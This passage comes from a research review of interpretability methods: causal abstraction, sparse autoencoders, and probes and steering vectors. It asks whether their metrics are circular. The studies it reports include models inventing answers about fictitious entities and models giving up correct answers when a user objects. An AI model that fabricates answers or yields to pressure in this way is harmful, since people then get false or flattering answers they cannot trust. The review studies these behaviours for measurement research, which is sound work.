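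The choice of null network determines what the test can show. For the location task, the researchers kept Pythia's trained embeddings (the token vectors that enter the first layer) and randomised only the layers above. A probe on the embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variance in latitude and longitude. Random layers reduced this to about 38%, while the trained layers did slightly better than the random ones at first and clearly better by the end. Keeping the trained embeddings isolates what the layers add. Randomising them too would have made the trained layers' contribution look much larger.

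Other options include reinitialising a single block, using a checkpoint from partway through training, shuffling the labels, and rotating the activations at random. Some are useless for some methods. For instance, an ordinary linear probe does equally well on rotated activations because its weights can rotate with them, so a rotation null cannot reveal a problem with the probe. The paper leaves the choice to the researcher but recommends reporting it.

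### Does the network follow this algorithm?

A probe shows at most that information is present. Researchers who want to show that a network carries out a particular algorithm often use a framework called causal abstraction. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) illustrates it with a small circuit that takes four bits. The circuit checks whether the first two bits match ($p$), checks whether the last two match ($q$), and outputs 1 if $p$ and $q$ are the same.

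To test whether a network works this way, a researcher needs two inputs, say 1101 and 0100. For 1101, $p$ is true and $q$ is false. For 0100, $p$ is false and $q$ is true. The output is 0 in both cases. If the value of $p$ from the second input replaces its value in the run on the first, both $p$ and $q$ are false and the circuit outputs 1. If some part of the network's activation stands for $p$, copying that part from the second run into the first should also change the network's output to 1. This swap is called an interchange intervention. Interchange-intervention accuracy is the share of input pairs for which the network and the algorithm give the same output after the swap.

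Geiger and colleagues built a tiny network in which the right part is easy to find. Two of its units compute $\max(0, x_1 - x_2)$ and $\max(0, x_2 - x_1)$, which are equal only if the first two bits match, so together they represent $p$. In a trained network, this information may be spread over many units. Researchers therefore train an alignment map, an invertible function that rewrites the activation in new coordinates, and reserve some of those coordinates for $p$. They swap these coordinates between runs and convert the result back into an ordinary activation. The standard method, distributed alignment search (DAS), trains the map to make the network's output after the swap match the algorithm's. Training therefore increases the same agreement that the accuracy score measures, although researchers compute the score on new inputs.

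DAS normally uses a linear map, but the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require one. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that without this restriction, any algorithm for a task can be aligned perfectly with any network that meets five conditions:

1. The possible inputs are countable, as texts and digital images are.
2. No layer gives two different inputs the same activation.
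3. At every layer, each possible output has some activation that produces it.
4. The network has room for the algorithm's steps in the right order.
5. The network solves the task.

Roughly, the proof works because an unrestricted map can act as a lookup table, and so perform the computation that the researcher attributes to the network. Since every input has its own activation, the map can identify the input and write the algorithm's value of $p$ into the reserved coordinates. After the swap, the inverse map can convert the new combination into an activation that leads to whatever output the algorithm requires. The third condition guarantees that such an activation exists.

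The fifth condition excludes untrained networks from the theorem because they can't do the task, but Sutter and colleagues tested some anyway. One task was to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to" with the right name. The proposed algorithm works out the order of the names and then picks one. With a flexible nonlinear map, interchange accuracy reached 100% in Pythia models with random weights, at every size from 31 million to 410 million parameters. The 31-million and 70-million versions never learn the task even when fully trained.

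In a much smaller network for comparing pairs of inputs, similar to the circuit above, the most complex map reached over 80% accuracy when the network's weights were random. But accuracy stayed near 50% with every kind of map for an algorithm that copies its first input and then computes the answer in one step. Sutter and colleagues attribute this to the limited capacity of the map they used.

One reply is to allow only linear maps. The 410-million-parameter Pythia model began to learn the names task after about 3,000 training steps. A linear map's alignment score roughly followed the model's performance and came close to perfect only when training was complete, while a complex map's score was nearly perfect from the start. Only the linear score was therefore informative about the network. Sutter and colleagues lean towards this reading but say they can't justify it formally. Linear maps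 also sometimes scored higher than the model did on the task, which suggests that the maps had learned some of the task themselves. Restricting the map also assumes that the network stores its variables linearly, which is often part of what researchers want to find out.

Another reply is that the theorem describes extreme overfitting, since a perfect map may exist without being learnable from a limited number of examples. But the maps in the experiments did generalise to unseen test data, so the usual held-out test would not have exposed them. A harder test did expose them, because accuracy was low when the test sentences used names that had not appeared in training.

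Philosophers of mind met a similar problem decades ago. On some early accounts, a brain carries out a computation if its states can be mapped onto the computation's states in the right order. As Geiger and colleagues recount, a series of "triviality arguments" then convinced many philosophers that this condition was too easy to satisfy. Geiger and colleagues think generalisation and prediction are the most fruitful way to approach the question of which mappings to allow, and the result with unfamiliar names supports their view.

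### A part that does more than the whole

Linear maps don't remove every problem. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) showed in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that swapping a single direction can change a model's answer through a route the model doesn't normally use.

In a simple example, a layer has two coordinates. The first is 4 for prompt A and −4 for prompt B, but nothing later in the network depends on it. The second could change the answer, but it is 0 for both prompts. Copying the whole activation from A into the run on B changes $(-4, 0)$ to $(4, 0)$, which has no effect on the answer.

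Now copy only the part along the diagonal direction $v = (1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$. The projections on $v$ are $p_A = 4/\sqrt{2}$ and $p_B = -4/\sqrt{2}$, so the result is

$$(-4, 0) + (p_A - p_B)\,v = (-4, 0) + (4, 4) = (0, 4).$$

The second coordinate is now 4, a value that neither prompt produces, and the answer changes. The direction $v$ seems to carry the difference between the prompts only because it combines two coordinates. One tracks the difference but affects nothing, and the other is a dormant coordinate that affects the answer but doesn't track the difference.

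Makelov and colleagues found a real case with DAS on the same kind of names task. The direction was in an MLP layer that, according to earlier work, contributed almost nothing. They expect such directions to be common in MLP layers, where many changes to the hidden units have no effect on the layer's output. They also argue that this may be why some edits to a model's factual knowledge work even in layers that don't seem to store the fact.

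Another description of the two-coordinate example is that the directions $(1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$ and $(1, -1)/\sqrt{2}$ both carry the concept and normally cancel out. Both descriptions predict the same result for the patch, so the algebra can't show which is right. Makelov and colleagues consider it implausible that so many layers would contain pairs that cancel perfectly. Wu, Geiger and colleagues replied in 2024 that the definition of an "illusion" was too broad, because it also ruled out explanations that everyone would want to accept. They also argued that the practical cases came from how Makelov and colleagues had trained and tested their directions.

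Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, avoid the question of what is dormant by comparing each part with the whole. Let $\Delta$ be the difference between the two activations and $w$ the gradient of the answer's score. To a first approximation, patching the whole activation changes the score by $w \cdot \Delta$, and patching along a direction $d$ of length 1 changes it by $(w \cdot d)(d \cdot \Delta)$. For a full set of perpendicular directions, these effects add up to the effect of the whole:

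$$\sum_i (w \cdot d_i)(d_i \cdot \Delta) = w \cdot \Delta.$$

In the example, $w = (0, 1)$ and $\Delta = (8, 0)$. The component of $\Delta$ along one diagonal has an effect of 4, the component along the other has an effect of −4, and $\Delta$ as a whole has none. A part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole without isolating the concept more cleanly, but only if the remaining parts push the answer in the opposite direction.

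The usual DAS objective selects such parts because it keeps rewarding a larger effect. On the CausalGym benchmark, the median DAS score was two to three times that of patching the whole activation. When Tanyel and Ayvaz patched a learned direction for film-review sentiment just before the output of Qwen2.5-0.5B, the answer moved three times as far as when they replaced the entire input. Across six small models, this ratio ranged from 2.0 to 4.8. Changing only the training objective, to match the effect of replacing the input, brought the results close to that effect in fourteen models.

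DAS can still find a direction that the network uses. Makelov and colleagues also found one for the names task in the residual stream (the running sum that each layer adds to) and confirmed its role with further experiments. But a larger effect is not better evidence that the network uses a direction. Patching the whole activation needs no training, so it is an easy baseline for any learned direction, and it reveals a failure that held-out accuracy can hide.

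### Features from an untrained network

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) try to find a model's concepts without anyone naming them first. An SAE has an encoder, which turns an activation $x$ into a long list of numbers $z_j$ that are mostly zero, and a decoder, which rebuilds the activation as a sum of learned directions $d_j$:

$$x \approx \hat{x} = \sum_j z_j d_j.$$

Each pair of a number and its direction is a feature. Researchers hope that one feature will respond to legal language, for instance, and another to DNA sequences. The standard training loss is

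$$\mathbb{E}\left[\|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda \|z\|_1\right],$$

where the first term penalises reconstruction error and the second penalises using too many features. Reconstruction and sparsity are also common measures of an SAE's quality. Since training optimises both, good scores mainly show that the optimisation worked.

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested whether sparse autoencoders (SAEs) that reconstruct activations well also recover the true features. They made artificial activations from 3,200 known directions in 100 dimensions, with about 20 directions active at a time. When some directions were much more common than others, each of the four kinds of SAE they tested explained about 71% of the variance. Three of them recovered only 7–9% of the true directions, mainly the most common ones, and the best recovered 43%. Researchers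 studying a real model don't know the true directions, so they can measure the variance explained but not the share of directions recovered.

Researchers therefore also ask whether the features make sense. In automated interpretability, a language model describes a feature based on the texts that activate it most, then uses the description to predict where else the feature is active. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) applied this test to SAEs from Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They compared the trained models with versions whose weights they randomised in several ways. The scores for trained and random versions overlapped in the largest model, but the random versions scored relatively lower in the smallest.

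A further control, which gave every occurrence of a word a fresh random vector, did score near chance. The metric therefore detects something, but this may be little more than whether each word has a consistent vector. Features of the random models tended to be active on one or a few tokens, such as "trainers" or "papers". In the trained models, features became less tied to particular tokens in later layers, and some fitted their descriptions well even though they were active on many different tokens.

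In a forum discussion, *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, one commenter made the same point in reply to the paper. Single-token features are the easiest to describe, so they raise a random network's average score. The discussion also quotes an experiment on a one-layer model with random weights from Anthropic's first SAE paper in 2023. The researchers also found many single-token features but couldn't make much sense of the others. Heap and colleagues accept that trained models have richer features, but they object to using the average score as evidence of them. They also point out that a random network may preserve the sparse structure of its input text, so an SAE that finds this structure could be describing the network accurately.

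Korznikov and colleagues instead kept the trained model and froze parts of the SAE at random values. The table gives their results for layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B with one type of SAE. "Sparse probing" measures how accurately the single best feature identifies a concept, where guessing gives 0.50. "Causal editing" tests whether swapping features can change one fact, such as the country Paris is in, while leaving others unchanged.

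| SAE | Explained variance | Sparse probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Decoder kept close to random start | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Random decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Random encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

The paper's conclusion that the baselines "match" fully trained SAEs is too strong. It cites baseline scores of 0.69 for sparse probing and 0.73 for causal editing, against 0.72 for the trained SAE on both, but those two baseline scores come from different baselines. No single baseline did as well as the trained SAE on every metric. Across the models and layers with repeated runs, the trained SAE was significantly better in all 30 comparisons on explained variance, 21 of 30 on sparse probing and 20 of 30 on causal editing.

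The most successful baseline is also less random than it sounds, because its decoder directions could change during training as long as they kept a cosine of at least 0.8 with their random starting points. Since $0.8^2 + 0.6^2 = 1$, such a direction can still have a cosine of 0.6 with a learned direction, whereas two unrelated directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02. This baseline scored 0.88 for automated interpretability, close to the trained SAE's 0.90. When the researchers instead froze the encoder at random values, so that training could not change what each feature responds to, only about 30% of the features scored above 0.7.

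The experiment still shows that the metrics barely separate a good SAE from a crippled one. In layer 19 of the same model, every version scored between 0.49 and 0.51 on causal editing. A new kind of SAE that scores 0.72 on sparse probing beats a random decoder by only 0.03, which a reader can't tell from the 0.72 alone.

### When several explanations fit

A researcher can beat every random network and still have the wrong explanation, because several incompatible explanations may fit the trained network equally well. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* treats this as the deeper problem and proposes a general way to describe it. An explanation $e$ is a simplified model that answers questions about the network, such as what the output would be if a certain unit were switched off. Its average error is

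$$\text{error}(e) = \sum_{q} m_q \, D(N_q, e_q),$$

where $m_q$ is the weight that the researcher gives to question $q$ (the weights add up to 1), $N_q$ is the network's true answer, $e_q$ is the answer that the explanation gives, and $D$ measures the difference. If only one of the allowed explanations has the lowest error, the task is identifiable. Interchange-intervention accuracy is a special case. There the questions are swaps between inputs, the allowed explanations are alignments with an algorithm, and each wrong answer counts as one error.

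In the paper's minimal example, a network copies a bit $X$ to two units, $A$ and $B$, and outputs 1 if either unit is 1, so the output always equals $X$. A researcher looks for the part of the network responsible for the output by switching off everything else. The output is still $X$ whether she keeps only $A$, only $B$, or both. All three explanations have zero error, so a comparison with random networks would give them the same p-value.

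Preferring the simplest explanation rules out the explanation with both units but can't choose between $A$ and $B$, because swapping them leaves the network unchanged. More data of the same kind wouldn't help. The researcher has to run a different kind of test, such as setting $A$ to 1 when $X$ is 0. The network then outputs 1, while an explanation that includes only $B$ predicts 0. Setting $B$ to 1 rules out $A$ alone in the same way, which leaves only the explanation with both units.

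Explanations of real models also vary. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) compares SAEs that differ only in their random starting values. In one comparison on Llama 3 8B, SAEs with about 131,000 features each shared only 30% of them. *Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility* compares this kind of overlap with the overlap between random dictionaries. When training compute was limited, the similarity between SAEs was within 1.5% of the random level, even though reconstruction seemed to have converged.

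Paulo and Belrose suggest treating an SAE's features as one useful way to divide up the activations, not as the definitive list of what the model uses. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* similarly recommends that, for any method, researchers report the whole set of explanations that fit, with the uncertainty about them, instead of the one the method happened to return. Interventions that would narrow this set are harder to find in a language model than in a two-unit network, because a backup pathway may matter only in some contexts, and nobody knows in advance which ones.

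## Do internal scores predict what the model does?

Circular scores are a problem because internal scores and behaviour don't always move together. A shift in activations towards "honest" doesn't guarantee more honest answers. Some recent studies take a direction that detects a behaviour and test whether pushing activations along it changes the behaviour, which it often doesn't. Others compute a score before steering and test whether it predicts how well steering will work. These predictions have been more successful.

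### 83 degrees apart

In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) measured the angle between a direction that detects a behaviour and a direction that controls it. They asked Gemma 2 2B questions about 50 real things and 50 invented ones, such as the capital of Norlandia. From layer 5 onwards, a linear probe told the two groups apart perfectly on held-out questions. Yet the model made up answers to about 70% of the questions about invented things.

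Both directions came from the model's output matrix, in which each token has a vector that raises its score. The detection direction was the average vector for cautious openings, such as "Unfortunately", minus the average for confident ones, such as "Paris". The control direction was the average for refusal words, such as "cannot", minus the average for compliant ones, such as "Yes". The cosine between the two directions was 0.12, an angle of about 83°.

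For a second behaviour, whether the model wraps JSON data in code-block markers, Galeone and colleagues used one vector as both the detector and the control vector, so the angle between them was 0° by construction, as they point out. Adding this vector at layers 20–25 removed the markers from every answer, which none of 100 random directions did. When they instead built a format detector from activations, it was nearly perpendicular to the control vector. They conclude that the angle does not predict whether a behaviour can be steered.

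The 83° angle is also partly a product of the method, because the word lists overlap. Both directions raise "I" and lower "The", while one raises "It" and the other lowers it. If the token vectors were equally long and orthogonal to each other, this overlap alone would give a cosine of 0.11. That may be why the cosine stayed between 0.12 and 0.20 in four models from three families. A detector built from activations avoids the overlap, and its cosine with the control direction was −0.06.

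The steering results are more informative than the angles. The activation-based detector separated real from invented things perfectly, but adding it made the model refuse less often. Adding the detection direction built from words cut made-up answers from about 70% to 40%. In a test with 20 invented things, the model refused 12 times without this direction and 17 times with it. Steering only along the part of the control direction perpendicular to the detection direction produced 16 refusals. Two perpendicular directions therefore worked about equally well, and "failed control" describes only the activation-based detector.

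*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* reports a similar result. Some vectors built for the same behaviour from different kinds of prompt steered about equally well, even though their cosine similarity was only 0.07.

In Makelov and colleagues' example, the first coordinate differed between the two prompts but had no effect on the answer. A perfect detector that resembles this coordinate can fail to control anything. Invented names may shift the activation along a similar direction as well as along one that affects the answer.

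### Accurate probes, weak steering

Yap (2026), in *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors*, trained probes for five traits of AI agents in Qwen 3.5-35B-A3B and turned the probes' weights into steering vectors. Yap ran the model on 50 tasks per condition and counted the tools it used without asking the user for help. The table shows each vector's best setting. $R^2$ is the share of the variation in the labels that the probe explained, and the effect is in standard deviations.

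| Trait | Probe's $R^2$ | Effect on tool use without asking | Tasks with no tool calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | 0.865 | +1.04 | 36% |
| Risk-taking | 0.795 | 0.00 | 70% |
| Eagerness to use tools | 0.792 | +0.39 | 26% |
| Deference | 0.737 | +0.80 | 46% |
| Persistence | 0.561 | +0.28 | 40% |

The risk-taking and tool-use probes were almost equally accurate and came from the same layer, and their vectors were about equally long. Without steering, the model made no tool calls in 38% of tasks. Only the tool-use vector made it use more tools on its own initiative. Yap concludes that the risk-taking direction is "causally inert".

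Yap measured risk-taking separately, as the share of tool calls that ran code or wrote files, and the risk-taking vector raised that share by 0.40 standard deviations. The deference vector, which Yap counts as a borderline success, made the model less deferential on the measure for that trait. The measures have problems too. A task counts as autonomous if the model never asks the user for help, so a model that has stopped using tools altogether gets the maximum autonomy score.

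The study shows that two probes with the same $R^2$ can give vectors with different effects. But with 50 tasks per condition, the effect of 0.39 has a margin of error of about ±0.4, and Yap reports no comparison with random vectors.

In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Jia and Mu (2026) inserted a mistake into the written reasoning of Gemma 2 9B and let the model continue. It could ignore the mistake, correct it, or follow it to a wrong answer. A probe predicted with 86.2% accuracy whether the model would follow the mistake. Jia and Mu then steered the model along a single probe direction at layer 21, in an experiment with 11,556 generations. None of the 726 answers in which the model had ignored the mistake changed category, and the probe direction did no better than four random ones.

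At the strongest setting, combining eight probe directions changed 14 of the 57 answers that had followed the mistake (25%), compared with at most 5% for any single direction. This was the best of 66 settings, so the true effect is probably somewhat smaller.

The probes were also worse at predicting behaviour than they first appeared. Jia and Mu initially labelled the answers with a keyword rule, and a probe reached 99.9% accuracy. But words in the inserted mistakes sometimes triggered the rule, so the probe could score well by recognising the kind of mistake, which is a form of leakage. When an AI judge labelled the answers instead, accuracy with the same activations fell to 75.0%. On 198 answers labelled by a person, a probe for ignored mistakes was right 66.7% of the time, while always guessing "ignored" would have been right 60.6% of the time. A direction from a probe like this might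 fail to steer the model partly because it barely tracks the behaviour.

The same doubt applies to the starkest negative result. In *Detection Without Correction*, Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026) used 500 trivia questions and seven models with 117 million to 7 billion parameters. They trained probes to predict whether a model would answer correctly, then steered along each probe's direction at six strengths. No wrong answer became right in any of the 42 combinations of model and strength.

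These detectors were weak, with AUROCs between 0.58 and 0.73. In the five models with at least 410 million parameters, the probabilities the model assigned to its own words predicted errors better. The test was also demanding, because steering can't supply a fact the model never learned, and a refusal counted as a failure. Even so, a correction rate of exactly zero is odd. The seven models gave about 2,400 wrong answers, and trying six steering strengths on each makes roughly 14,500 attempts. Any sizeable disturbance should correct a few answers by luck. The edit may therefore have barely changed what the models wrote, and a manipulation check would have helped test this.

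### Predicting which behaviours will respond

*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, a master's thesis, has some of the best evidence that internal scores predict what the model does. It covers 36 behaviours in Llama-2-7B-Chat, with each steering vector built from 250 contrast pairs and tested on 500 other questions. The internal score is the average cosine between each pair's activation difference and the steering vector, which measures how well the pairs agree. Behaviours with higher agreement showed larger steering effects. They also had a smaller share of questions on which steering pushed the model the wrong way, which ranged from 3% to 50% across behaviours.

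Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, found a similar relationship in six models and 38 datasets, using half of each dataset to build the vector and the other half to test it. Their best predictor was a signal-to-noise ratio,

$$\text{SNR} = \frac{\|\mu\|^2}{\mathrm{Tr}(\Sigma^+) + \mathrm{Tr}(\Sigma^-)},$$

where $\mu$ is the difference between the two group averages and the denominator is the total variance within the groups. Its correlation with steering success was 0.76, which corresponds to 58% of the variance. It was still 0.74 after they controlled for either the layer or the dataset.

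They also ran simulations in which they knew the concept's true direction. The ratio had a rank correlation of 0.91 with how well $\mu$ matched that direction. This suggests that the ratio predicts steering because a high ratio means the contrast pairs were clean enough to recover the right direction.

Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, found no such relationship. They steered Llama 3.1 8B towards 50 behaviours, from talking like a pirate to deception, and had GPT-4.1 score the written answers. The correlation between the separation of the two groups and the steered model's score was −0.045. With 50 behaviours, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.32 to 0.24, so chance alone can't explain the gap between −0.045 and 0.76.

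One difference is that Bas and Novak did not divide the separation by the spread within each group. Bhattarai and Alhanai report results without that step for their 26 datasets about personality and beliefs. The table gives correlations with steering success.

| Model | $\|\mu\|^2$ alone | SNR |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 14B | 0.64 | 0.81 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 0.67 | 0.58 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.72 | 0.80 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.60 | 0.76 |
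| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.03 | 0.70 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.12 | 0.65 |

In Llama 3.1 8B, the model that Bas and Novak used, separation alone has no linear relationship with success either. This probably isn't the whole explanation, since the rank correlation for the same model was 0.49. Bas and Novak also scored free writing, while Bhattarai and Alhanai measured the scores of two answer options. Bas and Novak used the steered model's final score rather than its improvement, so a trait the model shows even without steering would count as well steered. They also describe their separation measure inconsistently, sometimes as a distance between activations and sometimes as a difference in trait scores.

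Part of the positive correlation may come from arithmetic. Both the thesis and Bhattarai and Alhanai add each vector at its natural length. If $g$ is the gradient of the answer's score with respect to the activation, adding $\lambda\mu$ changes the score by about

$$\lambda\,(g \cdot \mu).$$

Bhattarai and Alhanai define steerability as the slope against $\lambda$, which is roughly $g \cdot \mu$, so doubling the length of $\mu$ roughly doubles steerability. The vector $\mu$ is the average difference across contrast pairs, and it is longer when the pairs agree because their differences don't cancel out. A behaviour with consistent pairs could therefore look more steerable just because its $\mu$ is longer.

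The length of $\mu$ can't explain the whole correlation. In the two Llama models, length predicts little by itself. It also shouldn't have much effect on the share of questions that steering pushes the wrong way, since a longer vector mostly enlarges the effect without changing its sign. Rescaling every vector to the same length before steering would show how much of the correlation remains.

### A pass mark for directions

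Aamir and Bin Adil (2026), in *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale*, set a threshold for their internal score before collecting data. They used 568 trivia questions to study how often eight models abandon a correct answer when the user objects. Their direction was the average difference in activations between conversations where the model gave in and those where it held firm. They compared conversations about the same question so that the direction would not simply separate hard questions from easy ones.

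A direction passed if its AUROC was at least 0.70 on questions not used to build it and it clearly beat directions built from shuffled labels. No model with fewer than 7 billion parameters had a direction that passed. Aamir and Bin Adil then deleted the direction from every layer and tested the model on held-out questions. The table shows the change in how often three of the models switched from a right answer to a wrong one.

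| Model | AUROC | Change (percentage points) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.778 | −4.8 | −8.3 to −1.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.710 | +1.4 | −2.0 to +4.8 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | below 0.70 | −2.1 | −5.9 to +2.1 |

Switches fell by about a quarter in Qwen2.5-7B. Aamir and Bin Adil conclude that the quality of a probe predicts whether its direction matters to the model. The evidence is weak because it comes from three models that differ in much more than the quality of their probes. The interval for Qwen2.5-1.5B also includes an effect as large as the one in Qwen2.5-7B, so the result does not rule out an effect there. Still, the experiment was able to show when the score predicted wrongly, and it did so in Llama-3.1-8B, where the direction narrowly passed but deleting it did not help.

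The paper also lists five measurement hazards, none of which makes a score circular. The closest to circularity arises when researchers search for a signal among up to 1,920 attention heads, the separate units of the attention step. Picking the best head inflates its score, so Aamir and Bin Adil compared it with the best head in each run with shuffled labels. But the hazard they report is that a threshold borrowed from a scan of about thirty layers rejected real signals among the heads.

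Most of the other hazards affect the measurement of behaviour. For example, running the models at lower numerical precision changed about one label in ten, and counting withdrawn answers as wrong could reverse a comparison. Errors like these can make an internal score seem to predict behaviour much better or worse than it does.

### The same number before and after steering

Researchers can measure the separation between groups of activations before steering and check it against the model's later answers. If they measure it after steering, the steering itself determines the value. Similarly, a barometer helps people forecast rain because they have compared many readings with the weather that followed. Pushing the needle to "rain" doesn't make it rain, and the reading no longer helps with the forecast.

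The thesis on 36 behaviours illustrates both uses. Adding a behaviour's steering vector to its negative group moves that group's average onto the positive group's. The distance between the averages after steering is therefore zero for all 36 behaviours, including those where steering moved the answers to half the test questions in the wrong direction. That distance can't predict which behaviours respond to steering, but the separation between the groups before steering varied across behaviours and did predict it.

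Raising a score does not necessarily improve steering, even if the score is a well-tested predictor. The thesis also tests seven kinds of prompt for building the vectors. Adding instructions or worked examples made the contrast pairs agree more closely, but no kind of prompt clearly produced better steering. Although agreement predicted differences between behaviours, it would be wrong to report higher agreement for a given behaviour as an improvement in steering.

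Evidence for a predictor also applies only to the outcome that researchers tested. The thesis used two-option questions, as did Bhattarai and Alhanai. Gains on such questions don't always carry over to free writing, as Raj found for refusal and hallucination.

### Was the intervention at fault?

A failed steering experiment doesn't necessarily mean that the direction is irrelevant, because the researcher may have steered at the wrong layer, at the wrong tokens, or with the wrong strength. The clearest example is Yap's autonomy vector, which had an effect of 1.01 standard deviations when Yap added it throughout the prompt and the reply, but only 0.02 when Yap added it at the same strength during the reply alone.

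Roy and colleagues steered at a single token position, just before the answer began. They accept that a better intervention might have succeeded.

The right strength also differs between models. Galeone and colleagues needed a strength of 15 in Gemma 2 2B, 5 in a Qwen model and 1 in a Llama model. The larger Gemma 2 9B was harder to steer with the same intervention, although the angle between its two directions was almost the same. Jia and Mu ran their steering experiments on that 9B model, at strengths of up to 10, so they may have found no effect partly because the model is hard to steer. Their partial success with eight directions also suggests that one direction may have been too few.

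However, a poor intervention can't explain all the failures. Galeone and colleagues' activation-based detector changed the model's behaviour in the wrong direction, and too weak a push would not do that. Yap's risk-taking and tool-use vectors used the same layer and had nearly the same length, so their effects probably differed because of their directions.

There is always another layer or strength to try, so a defender could use this reply to protect any direction from any result. A null result is stronger evidence against the direction if a positive control shows that the same procedure, at the same layer and strength, changes some other behaviour in the same model. Aamir and Bin Adil's positive control tested detection instead. Their method perfectly separated conversations with an objection from those without one in all eight models. This test is easy because the texts themselves differ,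 and it doesn't show that deleting a direction would have changed behaviour if the direction mattered.

Roy and colleagues' result is good evidence against using their vectors the way they did to correct trivia answers. It is much weaker evidence that the models don't use those directions, because a single intervention at one token may not have been enough to reveal that they do.

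## Which designs avoid circularity?

A researcher can avoid most circular scores by taking seven steps, several of which cost almost nothing.

1. State the claim, including what would make it false.
2. Work out what the metric would show if the claim were false. This exposes guarantees by algebra and, for flexible methods such as probes, many guarantees by fitting.
3. Report the manipulation check separately, so that a score guaranteed by algebra doesn't count as an effect.
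4. Measure the outcome with data and an instrument that played no part in building the method. This removes guarantees by fitting and, if the test also has a new format, much of the leakage.
5. Run null comparisons. These can expose all three kinds of circularity, but only if the null keeps whatever inflates the score.
6. Include a positive control, a case in which the test ought to find an effect.
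7. Measure side effects.

Stating the claim clearly, running a positive control and measuring side effects are useful, but they don't remove any circularity. Without a clear claim, nobody can say what it would mean for the claim to be false, and without a positive control, a failed test is hard to interpret. Measuring side effects matters because damage to the model can look like success.

### Before running the model

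Papers on model internals often make vague claims. Joshi and colleagues compared the wording of 186 claims from 50 such papers with the methods behind them, and judged that readers could take about half to mean more than the method had established. Verbs such as "encodes" caused part of the problem, though some researchers may use them only by convention. A steering experiment can support the claim that adding a vector makes a model refuse more often on the tested prompts, but it can't by itself show that the vector is the model's refusal mechanism, because other directions might have the same effect.

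Once the claim is clear, a researcher can often work out on paper what her metric would show if the claim were false. The projection on a steering vector would still rise by $\alpha$, and a probe with more weights than training examples would still fit every label. When she measures several layers after the edit, the algebra gets too hard, but she can run a control experiment instead. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) steers along a random direction, with pushes of the same size as the real ones, and projects the activations at later layers onto that direction. This shows how much of a meaningless push the measurement would still detect.

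Scores that would rise with any steering vector can still be used to record how strongly a model was steered. Raj reports the length of each added vector as a fraction of the typical activation length at that layer.

### Six common metrics and their replacements

| Metric | Source of the guarantee | Replacement test |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity to the steering vector | Algebra: adding the vector raises it | Score the model's answers without using the vector |
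| Probe accuracy on training data | Fitting: the probe has more weights than examples | Test on data from another source, and compare with shuffled labels that keep the suspected shortcut |
| Concept removal judged by the probe that guided it | Algebra or fitting: the edit deletes what the probe reads | Use separately trained validation probes, including nonlinear ones, and test behaviour that depends on the concept |
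| Teacher-forced edit success | Leakage of the answer's earlier tokens, and fitting to the edited question | Let the model answer freely, and include questions on which the edit should not apply |
| Naming an injected concept | Algebra near the output: the vector raises the word's score | Measure detection against trials with no injection, and remove the vector before asking |
| Reconstruction error | Fitting: training minimises it | Put the reconstruction back into the model and measure what changes, then repeat with an untrained network |

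A replacement metric can lead to a different conclusion from the original metric. *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control* (Bhalla, Srinivas and colleagues, 2024) measured how far sparse autoencoder reconstructions were from the original activations. In GPT2-small, the error was 1.64 times the length of the activation, which is worse than replacing every activation with zeros. Yet when the researchers put reconstructions back into the models they studied, the generated text was generally about as coherent as before.

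### Settings that stay fixed

New test data protect a result from circularity only if the researcher makes all choices before using them. Raj's settings carried over well to new two-option questions. Raj also chose each steering strength to keep the estimated loss on three multiple-choice exams within a limit, then tested it on new exam items, and never made a new choice because of a failure on those items.

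Raj allowed exam scores to drop by at most one percentage point and found a usable nonzero steering strength in 24 of 56 cases. Steering still changed the behaviour on new questions in 23 of those 24, but scores on new exam items also stayed within the limit in only nine. Steering looked safer on the original exam items than on the new ones. Part of this gap may come from Raj's cautious margins of error, which could rule out a setting that did little damage.

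Yang and colleagues chose one strength for each steering method using all of their English evaluation prompts. They acknowledge that this may make the chosen settings look slightly too good. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) points out a similar problem in searches without a fixed end, where ordinary estimates can mislead because researchers scan many candidate components and refine their hypotheses along the way. It proposes uncertainty measures that stay valid throughout such a search.

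Evaluation is less circular when it uses a different instrument from training, as well as different data. *Making LLMs Say What They Think* (2026) uses a probe to detect whether a hint influenced a model's answer, and trains models so that their written reasoning agrees better with the probe. It then checks the improvement with a behavioural measure of the hint's influence instead of the probe. But the same AI judge reads the reasoning whether the probe or the behavioural measure is used, so the check removes only the dependence on the probe.

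### Making a model mention coffee

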